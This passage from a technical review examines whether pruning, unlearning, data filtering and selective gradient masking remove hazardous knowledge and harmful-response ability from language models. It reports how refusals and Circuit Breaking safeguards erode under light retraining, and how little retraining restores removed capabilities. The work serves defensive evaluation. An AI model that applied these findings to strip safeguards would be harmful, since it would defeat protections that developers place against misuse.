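Orgad and colleagues also trained the models for one epoch on ordinary, harmless instructions, which is known to weaken refusals. The table gives StrongREJECT scores for harmful questions asked directly. The scores before training come from the English version of the translation test.

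| | Unpruned, before | Unpruned, after | Pruned, before | Pruned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

R is about 0.11 for Llama, 0.37 for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model and 0.66 for the 32-billion-weight one when the original score is taken from the unpruned model after the same training. The largest model regained about two thirds of its harmful score from training on harmless data. Some of this is probably weaker refusal rather than a rebuilt ability, since the unpruned models' scores also rose. The largest model had also kept more harmful ability after pruning than the others, so pruning may never have removed much of the ability that seemed to return.

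### Two readings of fast recovery

A capability may return quickly after retraining for two reasons. The knowledge may have remained in the model, and retraining only restored the model's ability to use it. Or the model may have relearned the capability from the retraining data.

A small model shows how they differ. Suppose it holds 100 facts, each with its own weight fᵢ, and every answer also passes through one shared weight w. The loss on fact i is

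L = (1 − w × fᵢ)²

In the intact model, every weight is 1 and every loss is 0. Setting w to 0 makes the model fail on all 100 facts, although every fact weight is still 1. For any fact, the gradient is then −2 for w and 0 for fᵢ, so the first step of training changes only w. If training on a single fact brings w back to 1, the model answers the other 99 correctly again.

Now suppose pruning leaves w at 1 and sets all 100 fact weights to 0. Training on a fact then gives a gradient entry of 0 for w and −2 for that fact's own weight. Training on 80 facts therefore restores those 80 but not the other 20.

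If the researcher trains and tests on the same 80 facts, R is 1 in both cases. In this idealised model, R on the 20 facts left out of training is the share of them that survived pruning, so it is 1 if pruning removed only the route and 0 if it removed all the facts. If pruning removed w and 40 of the 100 facts, including 8 of the 20 left out, the other 12 would come back and R would be 0.6.

The example also shows that a component count can be a poor measure of what survived. Setting w to 0 disables 100 facts by removing one weight, but this is very easy to reverse. The facts themselves are still in the model, and deleting them requires removing 100 weights.

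The retraining experiment with 30 harmful examples comes close to such a test. The examples came from a different collection than the 150 test requests, and 30 answers can't contain the details needed for 150 different requests, so any accurate detail in the recovered answers must have survived the pruning. This fits the earlier finding that weights chosen using one kind of harm also support the others, as a shared route would. Many of the recovered answers were empty, and the reason is less clear. Pruning may have removed some of the content, or 30 examples may have been too few to rebuild the route fully. Repeating the experiment with 30, 300 and 3,000 examples, all on subjects outside the test, would help distinguish these explanations, because any missing content that came back must still have been in the model.

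The other explanation is also plausible in some cases. In their experiments on emergent misalignment, Orgad and colleagues trained pruned and unpruned models on 5,000 examples of a narrow harmful behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice. The pruned models learned the behaviour as well as the unpruned ones did, even on the requests that the researchers had used to choose which weights to prune. A few thousand examples were therefore enough to teach the models a narrow harmful behaviour they had not shown before.

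### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two explanations and applied it to unlearning, which means retraining a model to remove particular knowledge. After the model had unlearned a set of facts, they retrained it on some and tested it on others of the same kind. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the work, Roger (2024) explains that retraining should make the model try to answer. If the information is gone and the facts are independent, accuracy on the held-out facts should stay low.

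Retraining recovered 88 percent of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning. This figure differs from R, which subtracts the score after unlearning. If a model's accuracy was 60 percent before unlearning and 25 percent after, recovering 88 percent of the original would bring it to 52.8 percent, and R would be 27.8/35 = 0.79. Even so, current unlearning methods appear to leave most of the information in the weights. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using methods that restore answers without adding new knowledge. For five of the unlearning methods it tested, recovery was usually higher on questions that require a chain of several facts than on questions about a single fact. The paper suggests that unlearning mainly blocks direct recall of a fact and leaves related knowledge from which the model can reconstruct it.

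Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, explain why training on some facts brings back others. Unlearning can make a right answer less likely by damaging anything that contributes to it. When they made "Paris" less likely as the capital of France, the same change worked against "Madrid" as the capital of Spain about 84 percent as strongly. General knowledge, such as what a capital is, behaves like the shared weight w in the example, so training on any set of facts that uses it will repair it.

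Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, is meant to leave the shared parts of the model unchanged. Before each unlearning step, it finds patterns of activity that are common across many texts and removes them from the calculation, so that the step mostly affects what is specific to the fact. Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP questions. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on 80 percent of them for 100 epochs, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20 percent. They smoothed out noise and recorded the highest accuracy during retraining, which is a stricter test than using the final value.

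On biology, CIR lowered accuracy after retraining 80 times as much as the best competing method did, and on cybersecurity 30 times as much. It also did less general damage. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent, but allowed the other methods a rise of 3 percent because those methods achieved almost nothing within the tighter limit.

These ratios are so large mainly because the competing methods barely lowered accuracy after retraining. Accuracy on four-option questions can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches the 25 percent expected from guessing, so an 80-fold advantage implies that the best competitor lowered biology accuracy by less than one point. The absolute scores are more informative. A weaker version of CIR, without the usual extra training to protect general abilities, left accuracy after retraining at 51 percent on biology and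 41 percent on cybersecurity, both well above guessing.

The reported results also use small test sets of 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, so 20 percent of each is only about 22 and 33 questions. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from good guessing, since retraining can teach a model how to take a test. The right answer was the longest option in 11 (52 percent) of 21 cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with one (14 percent) of another seven, but these are too few questions to be sure of the difference.

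In another of their experiments, which bears more directly on pruning, they retrained models after 50 unlearning runs. Retraining never raised accuracy above the level it had fallen to by the time the loss on general text had risen by 0.1 percent, so only the forgetting after that point was reversible. If the same holds for pruning, even a small loss of utility is a sign that some of the removal could be reversed. B-TAP's losses of utility were larger than this, since the rise in Llama's perplexity corresponds to an increase of about 2 percent in the loss. But the threshold may not apply to pruning, because it was found by trial and error with one family of methods, and CIR adjusts feed-forward weights rather than deleting them.

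Nobody has yet reported this kind of test for B-TAP with technical facts, though it would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could prune weights using a set of hazardous facts, retrain the model on 80 percent of them, and test it on the rest. As a control, they could give the same retraining to a model that never learned any of the facts. If that model's score on questions about the held-out facts also rose, the increase would reflect guessing or inference from related facts.

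### Models that never learned the knowledge

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared, on a small scale, how quickly several unlearned models and a model trained without the data to be forgotten learned that data. Models treated with the common unlearning methods relearned it quickly. The paper's own method slowed relearning more, but its model still learned the data faster than the one that had never seen it.

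The best reference for hazardous biology is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the data, and the others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The simplest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list, removing about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used a small language model to review flagged documents in the last stage and kept those it judged harmless. The filtered models were as good as the unfiltered one at unrelated tasks, but they did no better than chance on a version of WMDP that requires a model to complete a statement instead of choosing a letter.

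O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. They trained the models on 24,453 documents on related biology for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than any of the models with safeguards added after training. The researchers report that others had consistently undone such safeguards within several hundred steps. The experiment ended at 10,000 steps, so it gives only a lower limit on how much training it takes to teach the missing knowledge.

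They also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not improve the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. But Circuit Breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up, quickly stopped working. Recovery after training on unrelated text means the knowledge was there all along. This may be the clearest practical difference between knowledge a model lacks and knowledge it can't currently express.

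Filtered models are a less useful reference for harmful-response generation. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that filtering prevents a model from learning precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not from acquiring a general tendency, which requires no precise knowledge. If so, a model that had never complied with a harmful request might also learn to do so from 30 examples, provided it knew the subject. The fast recovery of B-TAP's pruned models would then show that they retained the knowledge, but not that they retained the mechanism for producing harmful answers.

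### Relearning cost as an alternative to a count

The relearning cost of a capability is the smallest amount of training that brings it back to a stated score. As noted earlier, it needs a comparison with a similar model that never had the capability, which a ratio provides:

relearning cost of the pruned model / learning cost of a similar model that never had the capability

The closer the ratio is to 1, the more of the capability pruning removed.

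For a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, the amount of retraining needed to restore a capability is a better measure than a component count, because it reflects what someone with the weights could do. Component counts have so far been a poor guide to whether a capability stays removed. DistilBERT lost half its neurons and the Llama model lost at most 0.001 percent of its weights, yet both regained much of their lost capability after modest retraining. Measuring retraining also avoids some of the problems with redundancy, because a researcher doesn't need to find every spare copy of a component. Any copy that pruning missed will make recovery faster.

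Like the size of a destroying set, the amount of training needed to restore a capability has to be estimated by search. An experiment shows only that a particular kind of training was enough, and better data or settings might require less. The measured amount is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, but a safety claim needs a lower bound. Failed attempts, such as the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, make it more credible that restoring the capability takes a lot of training, but they can't prove it.

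The number of steps is also a poor measure of how hard it would be for a person to restore the capability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, and that 300 million tokens is less than 0.1 percent of what their models saw in training. They think good data would be harder to obtain. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over 200,000 dollars to produce, even though they are only a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Evaluators should therefore report the number of training documents and the expertise needed to write them, as well as the number of steps.

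A model can show a dangerous capability without relearning anything. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage that contained the answer. Making facts hard to relearn therefore offers little protection when the model has a search tool. Combining filtering with Circuit Breaking prevented the models from using supplied passages in this way, but none of the models withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

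The amount of retraining needed to restore a capability also depends on how well the model performs on related subjects. A model that is very good at ordinary virology will probably learn hazardous virology from fewer documents than a weaker model, even if neither was trained on any hazardous material. Quick relearning could therefore mean that pruning failed, or only that the model learns quickly. Distinguishing the two requires a reference model that performs equally well on general subjects. The amount of retraining also doesn't measure how much of the model a capability uses. In the example with 100 facts, a model with the shared weight removed needs very little retraining whether it holds 100 facts or a million.

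Researchers could compare the two measures directly using the models from *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues have released. The filtered and unfiltered versions have the same design and the same amount of training. Researchers could prune WMDP knowledge from the unfiltered model at several levels, from thousands of weights to hundreds of millions, and record the number of weights removed, the utility lost, and the training needed to recover held-out facts. The filtered models would provide a baseline for models that lack the knowledge. If the training needed rose with the number of weights removed while utility held up, the number of weights would be some indication of how much of the knowledge had gone. If the training needed stayed low until utility collapsed, pruning would be a poor way to remove that knowledge, and developers would have to filter it out of the training data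 or confine it to chosen weights during training, as selective gradient masking does.

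## Keeping or confining a capability in a known set of weights

Removing weights shows which ones a capability needs. To find out how many are enough, a researcher keeps a set of weights, disables the rest, and checks whether the model still performs the task. If it does, the set is sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set is at most that large.

The weights that B-TAP finds fail this test, because Llama collapses when only those 80,000 or so remain. This is unsurprising, because Orgad and colleagues' method leaves out weights that matter for ordinary text, and a harmful answer needs those weights too. The small number of weights is another reason to expect the collapse. A neuron in Llama has 4,096 weights in each of three matrices and contributes nothing unless at least one remains in each. If the 80,000 weights lay at random positions in the layers, only one or two of the 14,336 neurons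 in each layer would still work.

A fairer test lets the researcher keep whatever the whole task needs, including the parts that handle language. If the researcher doesn't retrain what is left, the test finds a sufficient set, which is a particular group of weights that can perform the task with their existing values. Retraining changes those values, so the test then finds a sufficient size, which is a number of weights that can perform the task once they have suitable values.

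### Pruning a model down to one task

Michaud and colleagues compared several ways of making a small network for a narrow task. The simplest task was to recognise the even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained some small networks from scratch and distilled others, which means training a network to match the output probabilities of a larger one. They also pruned the larger network, either gradually during training or all at once with retraining afterwards. The larger network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and was 98.7 percent accurate. The small networks had to reach 97 percent.

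For a given number of neurons, both kinds of pruning needed less data than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning consistently reached 97 percent with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, or about 1 percent of the original 2,400. A network that small can evidently do the task, but training from a random start doesn't reliably produce the right weights.

In the second comparison, the models had to predict Python code. Michaud and colleagues trained transformers of nine sizes from scratch, with between about 4 million and 2.1 billion weights in their layers by the formula given earlier. They distilled others from Llama-3.1-8B. They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, removing 50 to 95 percent of its neurons and 50 to 90 percent of the channels in its residual stream, then retrained it on Python. For a given final size and amount of data, pruning gave a substantially lower loss than training from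 scratch or distillation. They call this result tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings for each size. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the original model, which makes sense only if that model has already been trained.

A lighter version of the pruning removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels, leaving 40 percent of the feed-forward weights (0.5 × 0.8) and 80 percent of the attention weights. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model's loss on Python had returned to its original value of about 1.3. A model with the same number of neurons and channels removed at random reached 1.301 at the same step. The ranked pruning did less damage at first, but retraining eliminated the difference.

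The result with random pruning suggests that the retrained model needs a certain capacity more than it needs particular components. But when Michaud and colleagues compared the straight-line importance scores used to rank components with the measured effects of removal, the correlation between their logarithms was 0.80 for neurons and only 0.05 for channels. Choosing channels by score was therefore close to choosing them at random. Pruning only neurons would better test whether the choice of components matters.

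The motive for this work was partly safety, since a model that can only write code might lack the knowledge that makes general models dangerous. Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show what else those models lost. The same method could in principle measure the sufficient size of a hazardous capability, but success would produce a small model that specialises in that capability, so researchers have good reason to use a harmless stand-in.

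### Holding a skill and learning it

A network can be large enough to hold a skill but unable to learn it from examples of that skill alone. In the parity experiments described earlier, 27 of 40 networks learned a composite task when also trained on its four simple parts, but none of 40 learned it when trained on the composite task alone. The successful networks had about 25,600 weights, which is therefore enough to hold the skill. The networks trained only on the composite task failed even though all of their 2 billion examples were of that task, compared with a fifth of the examples in the successful runs.

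Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the parity of each group of four bits in the first hidden layer and combine the four results in the second. The network then never has to learn the parity of 16 bits directly, which is extremely hard. The arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their number. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task with about 9,100 weights, and 16 of 40 did with about 25,600. These networks also learned more slowly than those with two hidden layers.

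If a small model trained on a narrow subject fails, it may have been large enough but poorly trained. A size at which training from scratch succeeds is therefore an upper bound on the smallest sufficient size, and possibly a loose one. Michaud and colleagues call their parity task fairly contrived and point out that narrow training works well in many fields. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. A hazardous task that combines general science with planning seems more likely than most to depend on broad training, but nobody has measured how strongly.

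### Training a model so that it can be pruned

Michaud and colleagues also gave networks a reason to keep a skill in few neurons, by adding a penalty called the group lasso to the training:

R = Σ over groups g of √(Σ over weights i in g of θᵢ²)

Each group contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron, and θᵢ is the value of a weight. Training minimises the loss on the wanted task plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

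For example, suppose each neuron has one input weight a and one output weight b, its effect is a × b, and the task needs a total effect of 1. A single neuron can provide this with a = b = 1, for a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Two neurons can each provide half the effect with a = b ≈ 0.71, but each then has a penalty of 1, for a total of 2. The penalty therefore favours the single neuron. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, would give a penalty of 2 in either case, so it would favour neither.

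The penalty also pulls on a neuron's weights with a total force of λ however small they become, whereas the pull of weight decay weakens as the weights shrink. Under the penalty, a neuron that contributes little to the task therefore shrinks to almost nothing, and deleting it then does no harm.

In the parity networks, 10,000 steps of this training on one composite skill made it possible to prune more neurons without losing that skill. The other composite skill, which had often been entangled with the first, could no longer be recovered at any level of pruning. In Llama-3.2-1B, the penalty also made the loss rise more slowly as neurons were removed, though the loss started slightly higher. Overall, pruning the ordinary model and then retraining it still seemed more efficient.

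Training with the penalty can greatly reduce the number of neurons a network needs for the wanted task without changing how well it performs that task, so a developer can shrink a sufficient set on purpose.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models at OpenAI that had few connections from the start. The models learned to predict Python code. After every training step, the team kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

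The experiment used 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86. Each node in a circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream, and each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search learned an on-off switch for every node while penalising the number left on, instead of ranking nodes by importance score. The researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation.

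The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on general Python code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuits were sufficient for their tasks, and disabling their few nodes while leaving the rest of the model running severely damaged performance.

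*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes this kind of training as a response to the general problem that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. But some sharing remains. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9.

The two kinds of set also differ in other sparse models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for circuits of 20 neurons behind single predictions, using 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. On average, the circuits reproduced the full model's probability for the predicted word almost exactly. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a median of 12 percent of its original value, but more than 20 percent remained for five of the 16 prompts. In some of these cases, the model evidently had other ways to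 predict the same word. Each circuit also explains only one prediction, which is much narrower than a task.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how Gao and colleagues count edges. A dense model has a weight between almost every pair of nodes that can connect, so its circuits include more edges, even if many contribute little. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found a related effect in pruned image-recognition transformers. After 70 percent of a model's weights were removed, its circuits had about 3 times fewer weights, and after 90 percent were removed, they had about 9 times fewer. But the models had shrunk by factors of 3.3 and 10, so the circuits took up no smaller share of what remained. Gao and colleagues used a stronger design, training sparse models from scratch and matching them to dense ones on loss, but reporting circuits as a share of all nonzero weights would still help.

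The approach also takes too much computation to measure dangerous capabilities in large models. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they had difficulty keeping circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of their tasks requires one choice between two tokens, so their nine-edge circuit for closing a string gives no basis for estimating the size of a circuit for designing an experiment.

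### Selective gradient masking

Another approach is to decide before training which weights will hold knowledge of a subject. Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 as gradient routing, which controls the parts of a model that each training example can change. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

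The model had 254 million weights in 16 layers. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. These parts contained about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7 percent of the model. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier, and training treated three kinds of text differently.

| Text | When the model reads it | When training updates the weights |
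|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | All weights are active | Only the designated weights change |
| A random 10% of the other articles | The designated weights are set to zero | Only the remaining weights change |
| The other 90% | All weights are active | All weights change |

For a biology article, training computes the gradient for every weight as usual, then sets it to zero for all undesignated weights, so the facts in the article can enter only the designated weights. Training on the articles in the second row gets the rest of the model to work without those weights. After training, the developer sets the designated weights to zero, without having to search for the right ones.

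The original gradient routing blocks gradients at the activations instead of at the weights. This also stops them from reaching earlier parts of the model, which disrupts training, and it lets biology articles change some weights outside the designated set. In the same biology experiment, a model trained this way finished with about the same losses as the filtered model had a fifth of the way through its training.

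Articles that the classifier misses are a problem for any method that relies on labels. An article about a disease may be labelled "medicine" and still contain a lot of biology. Shilov and colleagues studied such errors by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller model, with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the weights designated for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the designated weights anyway, probably because those weights had already begun to specialise in Spanish.

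### What happened to biology

Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two data filters. The weak filter dropped biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach each one. A penalty of 99 percent means an ordinary model reaches the same loss with 1 percent of the computation.

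| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |

The penalties are negative because the computation saved on biology went to training the filtered models on other subjects. Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking offers a better trade-off than either filter, because its loss on biology was higher at any given loss on other subjects. That is right over the whole course of training, but at the end of training the weak filter had removed nearly as much biology as masking, with far less damage to medicine and chemistry. The case for masking is strongest when labels are poor and even a little leftover knowledge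 matters.

Retraining is a harder test. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. The model treated with RMU, the unlearning method discussed earlier, took 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The masked model took 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of all the biology in the original data. The strictly filtered model also took 350 steps, and the weakly filtered model took 325. Relative to the strictly filtered model, the relearning ratio from the previous section is 1.0 for masking and 0.14 for RMU.

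The masked model was slightly worse at general subjects, which could have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general loss was about the same as the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, although its biology loss fell faster at first. They infer that some of the biology knowledge may have been removed only superficially, but that a substantial fraction was removed deeply enough to keep relearning slow.

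These models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so all the evidence comes from loss on Wikipedia text. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the data, probably far more than hazardous material would. The experiment shows that a developer can confine a broad subject to chosen weights in a small model, but it doesn't test whether doing so would stop someone from completing a hazardous task.

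### Is the designated number a measurement?

The 4.2 million designated weights are, by design, a destroying set for biology in this model. They make up 1.7 percent of its weights, but Shilov and colleagues chose that share before training began, so it doesn't measure how much of the model biology takes up. They designated the same 64 neurons and one head per layer for Spanish, in models ranging from 8 million to 64 million weights.

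The designated weights are also not a sufficient set, because they can't express any biology by themselves. When the model reads a biology article, all its other weights are active and supply the grammar, the vocabulary and any general science the article assumes. The designated weights hold what biology adds to the rest of the model, and how much that is depends on what the rest has learned from medicine and chemistry.

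The 4.2 million designated weights were too few, or the masking too strict, to hold the biology that an ordinary model learns. Even before removal of those weights, the masked model had a penalty of 85 percent on biology. Shilov and colleagues then tried a version with 256 designated neurons per layer, in which biology articles could also change the token tables and the matrices that carry neuron outputs into the residual stream. The penalty fell to 30 percent before removal and was 88 percent after it, so the model learned more biology but also kept somewhat more of it after removal.

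This matters to a developer who wants to give vetted researchers the full model and everyone else the version without the designated weights. The looser version changed both the masking and the number of neurons, so we can't tell which change helped. To measure how many weights biology needs, researchers could keep the masking rules fixed and vary only the number of designated weights, from thousands to tens of millions, recording the biology loss before and after removal. If the loss before removal improved up to some number and then levelled off, that number would estimate how many weights biology needs beyond what the rest of the model provides. Repeating the experiment on a single branch of biology would show whether a narrower subject needs fewer weights.

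Even a good estimate would apply only to models trained in this way. An ordinary model has no designated weights, and nothing in its training keeps biology separate, so the same amount of knowledge might be spread over many more weights that are shared with other subjects. A developer could use the estimate to decide how many weights to reserve in a new model, but not how many to prune from an existing one.

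### Hazardous knowledge and the size of the whole model

In the simplest sufficiency test, the set is the whole model, and the question is how small a model can be and still score well. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured WMDP accuracy in five Llama 3 models. Biology accuracy rose from about 55 percent with 1 billion weights to about 85 percent with 405 billion. They report similar patterns for the other subjects, including chemistry. Removing the models' refusal training made little difference to accuracy, as expected for a test that takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

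The largest model has about 400 times as many weights as the smallest, and its biology score is twice as high after subtracting the 25 percent expected from guessing from both scores. Each tenfold increase in size adds 11 or 12 points on average. There is no obvious size at which a model becomes large enough to have the knowledge, so any minimum size depends on the score chosen as the threshold.

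These numbers are much larger than the counts from ablation because they measure something different. The 1-billion-weight model includes everything it needs to read a question and choose an answer, along with much that has nothing to do with biology. B-TAP counts only the weights whose removal disrupts harmful answers in a model that keeps everything else. Removing about 80,000 weights could be enough to disrupt an ability that a model needs at least several hundred million weights to have.

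The curve also can't show how many weights the extra knowledge occupies. The 405-billion-weight model didn't need all of its 404 billion extra weights to gain 30 points on biology, because those weights also made it better at languages, mathematics and other subjects. A smaller model trained mainly on biology might do as well on this test, so the size of the smallest general model with a given score is only an upper bound on the number of weights needed for that score.

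These models were also trained differently. They come from three releases, and Michaud and colleagues cite the release that includes the 1-billion-weight model as an example of distillation combined with pruning. That model may therefore contain more knowledge than training on raw text alone could have given it. The low end of the curve partly reflects how well knowledge can be transferred from a large model to a small one. Better transfer methods would raise the small model's score without adding weights, which would lower the apparent minimum size for hazardous knowledge.
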